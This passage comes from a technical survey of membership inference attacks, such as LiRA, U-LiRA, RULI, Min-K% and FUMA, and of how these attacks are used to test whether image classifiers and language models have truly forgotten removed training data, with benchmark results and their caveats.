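| Sablayrolles and colleagues' threshold per example | 56.3% | 1.7% | 69.1% | 7.4% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The columns for members found show the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, which allows 25 false alarms among 25,000 non-members. At that false-positive rate on CIFAR-10, LiRA identified about 2,100 members and the global threshold identified almost none, although their accuracies differ by less than five points. The 2019 attack, which sets a separate threshold for each example, is less accurate than the global threshold but finds far more members.

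The global threshold is good at ruling membership out but almost useless for establishing it. Among the 1 percent of CIFAR-10 images with the highest losses, every image was a non-member. Among the 1 percent with the lowest losses, the threshold was right 48 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance, because many of them were easy images that the model had never trained on. On this model, the threshold did no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20 percent.

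Carlini and colleagues also measured what each part of LiRA contributes. Per-example thresholds alone found 1.7 percent of members. Converting confidence to φ raised the figure to 1.9 percent, and fitting normal curves raised it to 5.6 percent. The rest of the gain came from querying mirrored and shifted copies of each image, which had also been used to train the target. The offline version reached 7.1 percent.

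Carlini and colleagues also report results at a false-positive rate of 0.001 percent, where LiRA found 2.2 percent of CIFAR-10 members and 11.2 percent of CIFAR-100 members. These figures need more caution. At that rate, 25,000 non-members allow only a quarter of a false positive, so the figures are the share of members that scored above every non-member. They also chose each threshold using the true memberships, and Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues found that thresholds for so low a rate transfer badly from one model to another.

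Unusual examples are the most exposed to membership inference. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 images at a time to the CIFAR-10 training set and measured how far apart the two curves were for each image. The curves were close together for ordinary CIFAR-10 images, somewhat further apart for images of the same classes from another collection, and furthest apart for CIFAR-10 images with random labels. A model is unlikely to give a wrong label a high probability unless it has trained on that image with that label. Exposure also depends on the model. Some CIFAR-10 models with identical generalisation gaps differed a hundredfold in the share of members that LiRA could find.

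### How many shadow models, and how similar

The attack's main drawback is the computing time it needs. Carlini and colleagues trained each CIFAR model in six minutes, so 256 models took about 26 hours, but the attack needs just as many training runs when each one takes weeks. The benefit of additional models tapers off after about 64. With fewer than that, the attacker can't reliably estimate a separate standard deviation for each example and does better to use one value for all examples.

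The shadow models do not have to match the target exactly. The attack worked equally well when their training data did not overlap with the target's, but it found fewer members when that data came from a different source. Against one publicly available network, using shadow models of a different size reduced the share of members found from 5 to 4 percent. Guessing wrongly how the developer had altered the training images weakened the attack most.

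### Running the unlearning algorithm on the shadow models

To test unlearning, Hayes and colleagues changed the first of LiRA's two groups of shadow models, the ones that trained on the example. In their version, U-LiRA, each model in that group trains on the example and then unlearns it with the method under test. The second group has never trained on it. If the two curves have heights f and u at the target model's converted confidence, the estimated probability that the model once trained on the example is

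f / (f + u).

After perfect unlearning, the curves coincide and the probability is always one half. The forgotten curve can lie on either side of the other, so the attack can also exploit examples where unlearning has pushed the confidence too low.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 models, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training set. From each model they then unlearned 40 different forget sets of 200 dog photographs, producing 10,240 unlearned models. They used half of these as shadow models and half as targets. For each of the 5,000 dog photographs in the training data, there were 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it. The attack was tested on each target by how well it distinguished the 200 unlearned photographs from 200 dog photographs not used to train it.

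For comparison, they ran a global attack of the kind Kurmanji and colleagues used, a logistic regression fitted to the target model's own outputs on half of the forgotten and unseen examples. It was the strongest of several global attacks they tried. Access to the target model's outputs also gave it an advantage over U-LiRA, which learned only from shadow models.

Without unlearning, both attacks were more than 85 percent accurate. SCRUB and the method of Jia and colleagues, which fine-tunes with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, did best under the global attack. The global attack was less than 60 percent accurate against each of them, but U-LiRA was more than 70 percent accurate. Measured as an advantage over guessing, the remaining leak was two to three times as large under U-LiRA as under the global attack, which is the usual test.

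The unlearning methods rank similarly under both attacks. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who only wants to choose between methods may therefore be able to use the attack that needs less compute. However, its score is a poor estimate of how much privacy the chosen method provides.

The size of these leaks is specific to the experiment. The original models were only 73 percent accurate on test images because they trained on half the data, without altered copies of the images. They revealed far more about membership than good CIFAR-10 models do, so unlearning had more to remove. Hayes and colleagues also report the attack's accuracy rather than its true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, so the results do not show how many forgotten photographs an attacker could identify with near certainty.

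### Unequal protection

Hayes and colleagues next averaged the estimated membership probability of each dog photograph over 100 target models that were made to forget it, both before and after unlearning. Most methods lowered the probability for a large share of the photographs, but every method raised it for some. One method, which freezes the early layers and fine-tunes only the last ones on the retained set, changed the probability very little for most photographs.

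They trace the problem partly to the stopping rule. SCRUB, for example, stops when its average accuracy on the forget set is close to a reference value, but examples lose their influence at different speeds. By the time the average is right, the method has unlearned some examples too much and others too little.

Whether an example appears forgotten also depends on chance. For one photograph, Hayes and colleagues produced 100 models from which it had been unlearned, differing only in the order of the training batches. The attack classified the photograph as forgotten in 90 of them but not in the other ten. The same algorithm, run on the same data, may therefore protect a person who asks for deletion in one run and expose them in the next.

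SCRUB and the sparse method made more than half of the retained photographs of dogs easier to identify as members. A method that raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retained set did this to nearly 70 percent of them. Extra training on the retained set is the likely cause, as in Tsiolakis and colleagues' experiments. Hayes and colleagues suggest adding differential privacy to that stage, since people who did not ask for deletion have not agreed to give up privacy.

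U-LiRA can also miss leaks because it fits normal curves to the confidences, and unlearning can leave confidences with two peaks or a long tail. In an artificial example with two peaks, U-LiRA was about 58 percent accurate, while a version that estimated the shape of the curves from the data was nearly 80 percent accurate. On one real CIFAR-10 photograph, the accuracies were 50.1 and 55.6 percent.

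### RULI's two tests

The framework in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, called RULI, separates two questions that U-LiRA answers with one score. Both tests look at the same forgotten examples, but they compare them with different things:

| Test | Forgotten example | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Output of a model that trained on it and unlearned it | Output on the example of a model that never trained on it but has unlearned other examples |
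| Efficacy | Output of a model that trained on it and unlearned it | Output on the example of a model trained without it, with no unlearning |

Unlearning can make forgotten examples private without matching retraining, because it changes a model's outputs on everything, including examples the model never saw. Suppose unlearning lowers the model's confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 on both forgotten and unseen photographs. An outsider with only the unlearned model can't tell the two groups apart, so the forgotten photographs are private. But a retrained model would have given the forgotten photographs a confidence of 0.9, so the unlearned model still differs greatly from a retrained one.

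U-LiRA's published algorithm takes its comparison curve from retrained models and then applies it to an unlearned model, a mismatch that the RULI paper criticises. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, however, Hayes and colleagues drew the comparison models from the pool of unlearned shadow models, which is close to RULI's privacy test.

RULI also changes which examples to test. The model never memorised most random examples, so an unlearning method has little to remove. The evaluator first runs ordinary LiRA to find "vulnerable" examples, whose membership the attack detects with high confidence, and "protected" ones, for which the two likelihoods are about equal. In the most demanding test, the evaluator unlearns both kinds together and scores the attack on the vulnerable ones. RULI also estimates the shape of each curve from the data instead of assuming it is normal.

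An experiment on CIFAR-10 separates the effect of the new examples from that of the new attack. The table shows the privacy results, averaged over ten runs, with RULI's developers' own implementation of U-LiRA:

| Unlearning method | Examples tested | Attack | Accuracy | Forgotten examples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | Random, one class | U-LiRA | 53.8% | 1.1% |
| SCRUB | Random, one class | RULI | 53.3% | 1.7% |
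| SCRUB | Vulnerable | U-LiRA | 62.8% | 8.6% |
| SCRUB | Vulnerable | RULI | 65.5% | 11.8% |
| Sparse method | Random, one class | U-LiRA | 50.2% | 0.5% |
| Sparse method | Random, one class | RULI | 51.7% | 1.4% |
| Sparse method | Vulnerable | U-LiRA | 55.7% | 1.6% |
| Sparse method | Vulnerable | RULI | 54.4% | 1.4% |

The last column is the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Most of the increase comes from testing vulnerable examples. On those examples, RULI does somewhat better than U-LiRA against SCRUB and slightly worse against the sparse method. On random examples, it finds slightly more forgotten ones than U-LiRA against both methods.

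U-LiRA's 53.8 percent against SCRUB is also far below the more than 70 percent in Hayes and colleagues' experiment. RULI's shadow models were at least 88 percent accurate, compared with 73 percent for Hayes and colleagues' models, so they probably revealed less about random examples even before unlearning. The two papers also used different numbers of shadow models and different unlearning settings. Their percentages are therefore not comparable, even for the same method on the same dataset.

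On the mixture of vulnerable and protected examples, the efficacy test distinguished the sparse method's outputs from a retrained model's with 81.1 percent accuracy, compared with 67.4 percent for SCRUB. The sparse method is therefore better than SCRUB at hiding which examples were forgotten, but worse at reproducing a retrained model. In a related experiment, it correctly classified 45.1 percent of the retained vulnerable examples, whereas a retrained model classified 96.2 percent correctly. Its accuracy on the whole retained set was 94.8 percent, which largely concealed the damage to memorised examples that nobody had asked it to remove.

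Vulnerable examples were harder to unlearn when the forget set also contained protected ones. In a single run, the attack's AUC on vulnerable examples after unlearning with SCRUB was 57 percent when they made up the whole forget set and 73.5 percent when the set was mixed. The paper suggests that the protected examples weaken the correction to the vulnerable ones because each update averages over a batch, but it does not test this explanation.

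In another test, the evaluators planted vulnerable examples among random ones and compared RULI with a global attack fitted to the same vulnerable examples. Across four unlearning methods on CIFAR-10, RULI's true-positive rate at a 1 percent false-positive rate was on average almost 12 times the global attack's. The exact multiple is uncertain because, with 250 unseen examples, a 1 percent false-positive rate allows only two false positives. RULI also did better on a vision transformer, a larger kind of image model, trained on Tiny-ImageNet. After SCRUB, RULI found 10.9 percent of the planted examples and the global attack found 1 percent.

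These results describe the people at greatest risk and would overstate the risk to a typical person. Testing this group is reasonable for a right that each person holds individually, provided the evaluator says how the group was chosen.

### Degrees of forgetting and the price of measuring them

A more basic objection is that membership attacks were designed to decide whether an example was in the training data, while approximate unlearning leaves examples partly unlearned. In *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) define the completeness of unlearning for one example as how far the model's response has moved from the one it learned in training toward the one it would give an unseen example. They argue that an attack can separate the two ends of this scale well but still be bad at placing examples along it.

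Testing this requires models whose degree of forgetting is known. As substitutes, Wang and colleagues used models at known stages of learning. They took ten models that had not trained on the original model's data and trained them on it until they matched its accuracy, saving 20 checkpoints. They gave every training example a membership score based on the checkpoint, such as 5/20 at the fifth. They measured how well each attack's scores put the examples in the right order, using a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect order and 0 for no relation. Every attack that needed shadow models used only one.

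| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss only, no shadow model | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| LiRA, without the original model | −0.18 | 0.34 |
| LiRA, with the original model | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Wang and colleagues' measure, IAM | 0.48 | 0.71 |

IAM uses a scale that runs from the original model's response to an example to the shadow model's response. It interpolates between them to estimate how far along the scale the unlearned model's response lies. Its scores follow the checkpoints better than LiRA's, but the correlation is only 0.48, so many CIFAR-10 examples are still in the wrong order.

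The checkpoints are an imperfect stand-in for partly unlearned models, because a model halfway through learning an example may not behave like one halfway through forgetting it. Gradient ascent, for instance, can push confidence on a forgotten example below that of any model that never trained on it, which this scale cannot represent. All examples at one checkpoint also get the same score, although models learn some examples much sooner than others. The experiment therefore supports the claim that standard attack scores are poor measures of the degree of unlearning, but it does not establish how well IAM measures real approximate unlearning.

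LiRA also loses most of its strength when it has only one shadow model. In a separate task, distinguishing 500 removed CIFAR-10 images from retained ones after retraining, its AUC was 63.4 percent, about the same as the loss-only attack's 63.2 percent. IAM reached 67.1 percent. On CIFAR-100, IAM with one shadow model still had a higher AUC than rival attacks with more than 100. However, in ordinary membership inference with 254 shadow models, IAM did not outperform existing attacks at low false-positive rates.

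Wang and colleagues justify the limit of one shadow model by arguing that unlearning exists to avoid retraining, so a check that needs dozens of training runs defeats the purpose. Training even one shadow model may take more computation than removing the data exactly. RULI's developers concede that shadow models add computation. For a test with 1,200 target examples, they estimate that U-LiRA takes about 270 times as much computation as training one shadow model, and RULI about 36 times as much.

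How much this objection matters depends on what the test is for. A researcher testing whether a method works can train shadow models once, on a small network, and publish the result. A company that has to check each deletion request on a large model can't train them every time, and with the compute needed for the check it could have retrained the model instead. It would have to rely on earlier trials of the method, or on measures that need less compute but give weaker evidence when they find no leak.

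### Attackers who see the model before and after

RULI's privacy test assumes an attacker who can query only the unlearned model. But a customer of an online service may also have queried the model before a deletion. Such an attacker can use the older model's outputs as a reference for each example, much as LiRA uses shadow models.

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen et al., 2021) trained an attack classifier to identify deleted examples from the model's outputs before and after deletion. Retraining without those examples does not prevent the attack, because the original model was trained on them and the difference between the two models' outputs can reveal which examples were removed. A successful attack therefore does not show that the unlearning method failed.

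Later work turns the comparison on people whose data stayed. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, consider an attacker who asks for some of their own data to be deleted and queries the model before and after. For each example, the attacker computes

confidence after unlearning − confidence before unlearning.

Both versions of the model trained on the retained examples and are confident about them, so the difference in their confidence stays near zero. The difference fluctuates more on examples that neither version trained on. The attacker learns these two patterns from shadow models and applies one rule to all examples, so the attack doesn't need a separate curve for each one.

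Xue and colleagues removed 5 percent of the training data by retraining and tested the attack on equal numbers of retained and unseen images:

| Dataset and network | Old model only | New model only | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.2% | 85.8% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 82.2% | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 70.0% | 70.2% | 82.1% |
| SVHN, small convolutional | 68.7% | 69.6% | 82.2% |

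The gain on the CIFAR-10 ResNet needs careful interpretation, because the network's accuracy on unseen images fell from 81.3 to 67.1 percent after retraining. A drop that large would by itself shift the confidence on many non-members. On SVHN, the comparison still added about 12 points although accuracy fell by less than one point, so the effect does not depend on a large loss of accuracy. Part of the effect may have little to do with deletion, since any two separately trained models would tend to disagree more on unseen examples than on ones both have memorised.

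The attack was weaker against approximate unlearning, which also disturbs the model's outputs on retained data, but it still did better than the other attacks Xue and colleagues tried. Differential privacy reduced the attack to roughly the level of guessing, but it also lowered the model's accuracy by 33 to 43 percentage points.

Fu and colleagues combined the two aims in an attack that sorts examples into forgotten, retained and unseen. It feeds the model's confidences from before and after unlearning to a small neural network. On CIFAR-100 with a retrained ResNet-18, it scored 80 percent over the three groups on F1, which combines precision with the share of examples found. An adapted version of Chen and colleagues' attack scored 62 percent, and an ordinary attack run separately on the models from before and after unlearning scored 57 percent. The scores of Fu and colleagues' attack varied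 widely with the data, from 57 percent on CINIC-10 after gradient ascent to 96 percent on Tiny-ImageNet with Bourtoule and colleagues' split training. Their attack generally did better against exact unlearning than against approximate methods, which leave the confidence on some forgotten examples nearly unchanged.

Fu and colleagues also report that an ordinary attack, which uses one version of the model at a time, correctly identifies more of the retained examples after unlearning than before. On CIFAR-10, the share rose from about 80 percent to over 90 percent when the unlearning was done by retraining. They do not give the false-positive rates for these figures, so the attack may have labelled more examples as members whether or not they were. Of the three defences they tried, dropout balanced privacy and model accuracy best, ahead of differential privacy and returning only the predicted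 label.

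## The same test on language models

Researchers apply the confidence threshold attack to language models by treating every word of a text as a label for the model to predict. The attack is weak on text from pretraining, the model's initial training on vast collections of text. It can be much stronger on text that the model learned later from a small dataset, and unlearning benchmarks often test the removal of such text.

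### From a class label to a text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the correct label is the token that actually follows. If a text has N tokens and p_i is the probability of token i given all the tokens before it, the text's score is

average log-probability = (1/N) × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N).

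The attack classifies a text as a member of the training data if the average log-probability the model assigns to its tokens is at or above a threshold. Averaging keeps long texts from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. The loss on the text is this average with its sign reversed. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. The attacker needs the probability of each token in the text but not the model's parameters.

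This score depends heavily on how predictable the text is. Suppose a letter ends with "Thank you for your time and consideration". A language model will give most of those words a high probability whether or not it trained on that letter, because the phrase appears in thousands of others. Common phrases therefore cause false positives, just as easy photographs do in image classification.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) tested three corrections for this in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. Each compares the loss with a rough measure of how predictable the text is in general. The first measure is the text's size after file compression (zlib), which shrinks repetitive text the most. The second is the loss on a lower-case copy of the text, and the third is the loss of a smaller model trained on the same data. None of the corrections helped on average. The plain loss had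 an AUC of 67 percent, and the corrected versions had AUCs of 61 to 66 percent.

### Averaging only the least likely tokens

Shi and colleagues' own method, Min-K% Prob, ignores the predictable tokens. They reasoned that an unseen text is likely to contain a few words that the model finds very improbable, while training on a text makes such words less surprising. The attacker selects the k percent of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their log-probabilities:

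Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ ln p_i, summed over the E selected tokens.

The test again classifies a text as a member if its score is at or above a threshold. As an example, two invented texts have five tokens each. The first is moderately predictable throughout, and the second is a stock phrase with one surprising name.

| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.02, 0.80 |
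| Average over all five tokens | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| Average over the lowest two (k = 40) | −1.06 | −2.07 |
| Lowest one only (k = 20) | −1.20 | −3.91 |

The loss attack can't separate these texts, but Min-K% ranks the first as the more likely member. That ranking relies on the hypothesis about surprising words, but a rare name can also have a low probability in a text that the model trained on only once.

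Shi and colleagues tried values of k from 10 to 50 and settled on 20. Min-K% had an average AUC of 72 percent over five models, five points higher than the plain loss attack. Both attacks did better on longer texts and larger models. A successor, Min-K%++, normalises each token's log-probability before averaging the lowest ones, as *Gap-K%* (2026) explains.

### Why pretraining leaves a weak signal

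Shokri and colleagues' image classifier made up to 100 passes over its training photographs. A large language model is typically trained on each pretraining text about once, among up to trillions of tokens. One text therefore contributes to very few of the model's updates, and many later updates can weaken its effect. Shi and colleagues cite supporting theoretical results, in which the limit on how far an example can change a model's output rises with the number of times the example occurs and with the learning rate, and falls as the dataset grows.

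Membership is also less clear-cut for text than for photographs. An article that was never in the training data may share long passages with articles that were, and training on those passages can raise the probability the model assigns to the whole article.

Stronger attacks are hard to run on models this large. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers consider membership inference unsuitable for large language models because it typically needs many shadow models. It was therefore unclear whether the poor results came from the low-compute attacks or from the models themselves.

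### A strong attack on 4,000 models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues addressed this in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) by running LiRA, which compares the target with models trained with and without each text. They trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on subsets of C4, a large collection of web text. Most attacks used 128 reference models, their term for shadow models. When they doubled an even larger set of reference models, the AUC rose by only 0.2 percent, so having too few probably does not explain the results.

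For the main test, they trained each target model for a single pass over its data, with about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly used to get the best model from a given amount of compute. The attack's AUC ranged from 54.7 to 69.9 percent. The model with 85 million parameters was the most exposed and the one with 489 million the least, so exposure did not rise steadily with size. The attack beat guessing but was far less effective than on heavily overfitted image classifiers.

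The attack works much better when a model has trained on the same data more than once. Its AUC against a 44-million-parameter model was 62.0 percent after one pass over the full dataset and 74.4 percent after two passes over half of it, although the total amount of training was the same. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 57.3 percent after one pass to 79.7 percent after ten.

An attack can perform about equally well across training runs while its verdicts on individual texts change. Hayes and colleagues trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same 500,000 or so texts, changing only the random seed that set the order of the texts. The attack's AUC stayed close to 75 percent. But with the false-positive rate fixed at 2 percent, the verdicts on about 18 percent of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips across the 127 models. One reason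 may be that texts seen near the end of training are easier to detect, and each new order puts different texts there.

These models are small by current standards, so the experiments do not show how well a similar attack would work on a model hundreds of times larger.

### How dates and duplicates inflate scores

Min-K%'s original score of 72 percent comes from WikiMIA, a benchmark that Shi and colleagues built from 394 Wikipedia articles on events after the start of 2023 and 394 articles written before 2017. The dates make it nearly certain which articles were in a model's training data, since a model released in 2022 cannot have trained on an article from 2023. But the two groups also differ in subjects, names and years, so an attack can score well by detecting recent news.

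A classifier that never queries the model can reveal this problem. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a classifier based only on word counts found 94.7 percent of WikiMIA's members at a false-positive rate of 5 percent, far outperforming the best membership attack proposed on that benchmark. High scores on WikiMIA are therefore poor evidence that a model reveals its training data. Shi and colleagues' test on copyrighted books, where Min-K% had an AUC of 88 percent, has a similar weakness because all the unseen books were first published in 2023.

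Removing duplicates can also make members and non-members differ. Suppose a collection contains two copies of a rare document. If both fall into the training set, a developer who removes duplicates keeps one, but if both fall into the held-out set and the developer checks that set only against the training data, both stay. Repeated documents are then more common among non-members. Wang and colleagues report that a word-count classifier has reached an AUC of 86 percent on some data prepared this way. They recommend removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it at random.

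For models already trained, the training order provides a fair split between members and non-members. Developers shuffle the data before training, so texts used before a given step and texts scheduled for after it come from the same distribution. *CheckMIABench* takes a copy of the model saved at that step and treats the earlier texts as members and the later ones as non-members. On Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the AUC was about 51 percent for the loss attack and 49 to 50 percent for Min-K%. None of the six attacks did significantly better than guessing. Word-count classifiers also scored about 50 percent, as expected with a fair split.

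### A benchmark covering later training

Most of these tests concern pretraining. Developers now usually follow it with "mid-training" on smaller, higher-quality collections, then "post-training" on examples of how to respond to users. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 attacks on all three stages, using OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, whose training data is public. They matched members and non-members for vocabulary in every case, and for date and quality where they could. They also rejected any non-member with 20 percent or more of its 13-token sequences in the training data. A word-count classifier had an average AUC of 50 percent on the resulting sets.

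The table gives AUCs for four of the attacks, averaged over the model sizes.

| Attack | Pretraining | Mid-training | Post-training | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 56% | 74% | 66% | 65% |
| Loss compared with compressed size | 59% | 78% | 67% | 68% |
| Min-K% | 57% | 75% | 66% | 66% |
| Min-K%++ | 51% | 56% | 61% | 56% |

No attack had an overall AUC above 68 percent, and Min-K% was barely better than the plain loss. The high mid-training figures come mainly from a curated set of school mathematics problems, which were much easier to detect than other data. When the benchmark's developers deliberately mismatched the members and non-members, AUCs changed by up to 42 percentage points, which is more than the difference between guessing and the best attack.

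The pretraining scores are somewhat higher than in *CheckMIABench*. The models differ, but the filter may also contribute. It removes non-members that share long phrases with the training data, so the remaining non-members contain less familiar text. A word-count classifier would not detect this difference because it ignores word order.

### MUSE's privacy-leakage score

To test unlearning, the evaluator compares forgotten texts with unseen ones. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses this comparison as one of six tests for unlearned language models. The others cover verbatim copying, knowledge of the removed text, performance on retained material, large forget sets and repeated requests. Its news task randomly divides BBC articles published after August 2023 into forget, retained and unseen sets, which avoids the problem with dates.

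The evaluator runs Min-K% on the forget and unseen sets, for both the unlearned model and a retrained one, and computes

PrivLeak = 100 × (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model.

The ideal PrivLeak is zero. The AUC here runs in the opposite direction from the usual one. It is near zero when the texts meant to be forgotten still look like training data, and near 100 percent when they look less familiar than unseen texts. So a negative PrivLeak means too little forgetting, and a positive one too much. For example, if the retrained model's AUC is 50 percent and the unlearned model's is 30 percent, PrivLeak is −40.

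The table shows some of the news results for a model with 7 billion parameters. The AUCs are calculated from the formula and the retrained model's AUC of 47 percent. The last column measures how closely the model's answers to questions about retained articles match the correct answers. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers the probability of the forgotten texts relative to the original model.

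| Model | PrivLeak | AUC | Score on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −99.8 | 0% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 0 | 47% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.2 | 49% | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on the retained set | 108.1 | 98% | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing outputs on the retained set | −96.1 | 2% | 44.8 |
| NPO | 24.4 | 58% | 0.0 |
| NPO, with training on the retained set | 105.8 | 97% | 40.5 |

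Plain gradient ascent came closest to the ideal, but it damaged the model so badly that it could no longer answer questions about the articles it was meant to keep. The good attack score probably came from this damage, as in Tsiolakis and colleagues' run on faces. The versions with extra training on the retained set kept more of the model's knowledge, but the attack could identify the forgotten articles almost perfectly by their low probabilities.

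The attack also separates articles to be forgotten from unseen ones almost perfectly on the original model, whereas attacks on pretraining data barely beat guessing. The difference probably arises because Lee and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model on only 2.4 million tokens of news. Their results apply to removing fine-tuning data, and a PrivLeak near zero would mean much less for a text that the model saw once in pretraining.

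PrivLeak scores from different datasets are not directly comparable, because the scale also varies with the dataset. Without any unlearning, the score was −99.8 on news but −57.5 on a second task that removes the Harry Potter books. The largest possible positive score depends on the retrained model's AUC. It is about 113 when that AUC is 47 percent, but 25 when the AUC is 80 percent.

### What later evaluations changed

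PrivLeak remains in use. *GROM* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method without iterative fine-tuning, reports a score of −3.80 on MUSE's news task, compared with scores above 100 for NPO and another older method. *EvoMU* (2026) also uses PrivLeak, but warns that Min-K% can be sensitive to the choice of texts and vary widely between random samples. So a single score close to zero is weak evidence unless the evaluator repeats the test on other samples.

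*OpenUnlearning* (2025), a framework that combines several benchmarks, includes membership inference attacks among its privacy measures. Following it, *Less is More* (2026) reports |AUC − 0.5| alongside PrivLeak. This simpler measure does not require a retrained model, but unlike PrivLeak, it does not account for existing differences between the forgotten and unseen texts.

In their 2024 work on inexact unlearning, Hayes and colleagues adapted U-LiRA to a language model fine-tuned on 1,000 instruction examples and 300 handcrafted ones, some containing invented personal details. They again found that a weaker attack could wrongly suggest that unlearning had succeeded. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) applies a similar attack to the most vulnerable training texts. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* criticises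 the usual practice of removing texts at random, because some groups' data may be at greater risk than average.

### Finding out which text a developer removed

An attacker may instead want to know what a developer chose to remove. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) tests this with Forensic Unlearning Membership Attacks (FUMA), covering 258 unlearned models and four unlearning methods. The best attack identified forgotten examples with up to 99 percent accuracy.

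In *FUMA*, another version of the same paper, Mou, Deepak and colleagues started with LLaMA-2 7B and usually made it unlearn a single question and answer, with 600 passes over that pair. The attacker receives the unlearned model and a list of questions without answers, and knows that exactly one of them was the one unlearned. With five candidates, random guessing is right 20 percent of the time.

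| Attack | Candidates from all topics | Candidates on one topic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 reads the model's answers | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Highest loss on the question | 19.8% | 14.8% |
| Lowest loss over several sampled answers | 22.7% | 20.7% |
| Largest gradient | 40.5% | 34.6% |
| Gradient in the adapter compared with the rest | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The last two attacks need the model's parameters. The best one relies on the unlearning having changed only an adapter, a set of small matrices added to the original network. It computes the gradient for each candidate question and picks the one whose gradient is largest in the adapter relative to the rest of the network. It was still 98 percent accurate with 1,000 candidates. In a further test on 30 models, the attacker had no short list and first narrowed down the topic. That attack found the right question among 2,878 in 90 percent of cases.

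Mou and colleagues suggest that unlearning creates a steep local rise in the loss around the forgotten example. The loss may still be lower than on a harder question, so a loss threshold misses it, but the gradient measures the steepness. An attacker who also has the original model can subtract one model's loss from the other's, which raised accuracy from 19.8 to 49.3 percent. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* also describes an attack that queries the model before and after unlearning. Fu and colleagues tried their three-way version on a small language model fine-tuned to classify text.

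The 99 percent figure comes from favourable conditions. It is an average over 101 of the models. The attack experiments mainly used one unlearning method, gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while training on retained data. The attacker could also see which parameters belonged to the adapter. When the attack used only gradients from outside the adapter, its accuracy was 32.7 percent. Mou and colleagues expect their findings to extend to models without adapters, but they did not test any.

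FUMA also asks a different question from ordinary membership inference:

| Question | Texts to identify | Comparison texts |
|---|---|---|
| Was this text in the training data? | Members | Texts never used in training |
| Has the model forgotten this text without a trace? | Forgotten texts | Texts never used in training |
| Which text did the developer unlearn? | Forgotten texts | Other texts, which the model may still know |

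A text can be in the original training data without being in the forget set, so failing to find signs of unlearning does not show whether the model trained on it. Signs of unlearning can also be stronger than signs of training, because pretraining may use a text only once, among billions of others, while unlearning can apply hundreds of updates aimed at a single example. An attacker may therefore be able to identify a deleted text even if its membership was almost undetectable before unlearning.

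An attack score no better than guessing may not be the right target for FUMA either. A model retrained without one answer would still know the others, and that gap could make the missing answer stand out. A high score is evidence that an attacker can discover what was removed, but it does not prove that the model still contains that information.

An attacker can sometimes detect unlearning without any candidate text. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* used a simple classifier to identify unlearned models from their outputs. The classifier was over 90 percent accurate even on prompts unrelated to the removed material, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models.
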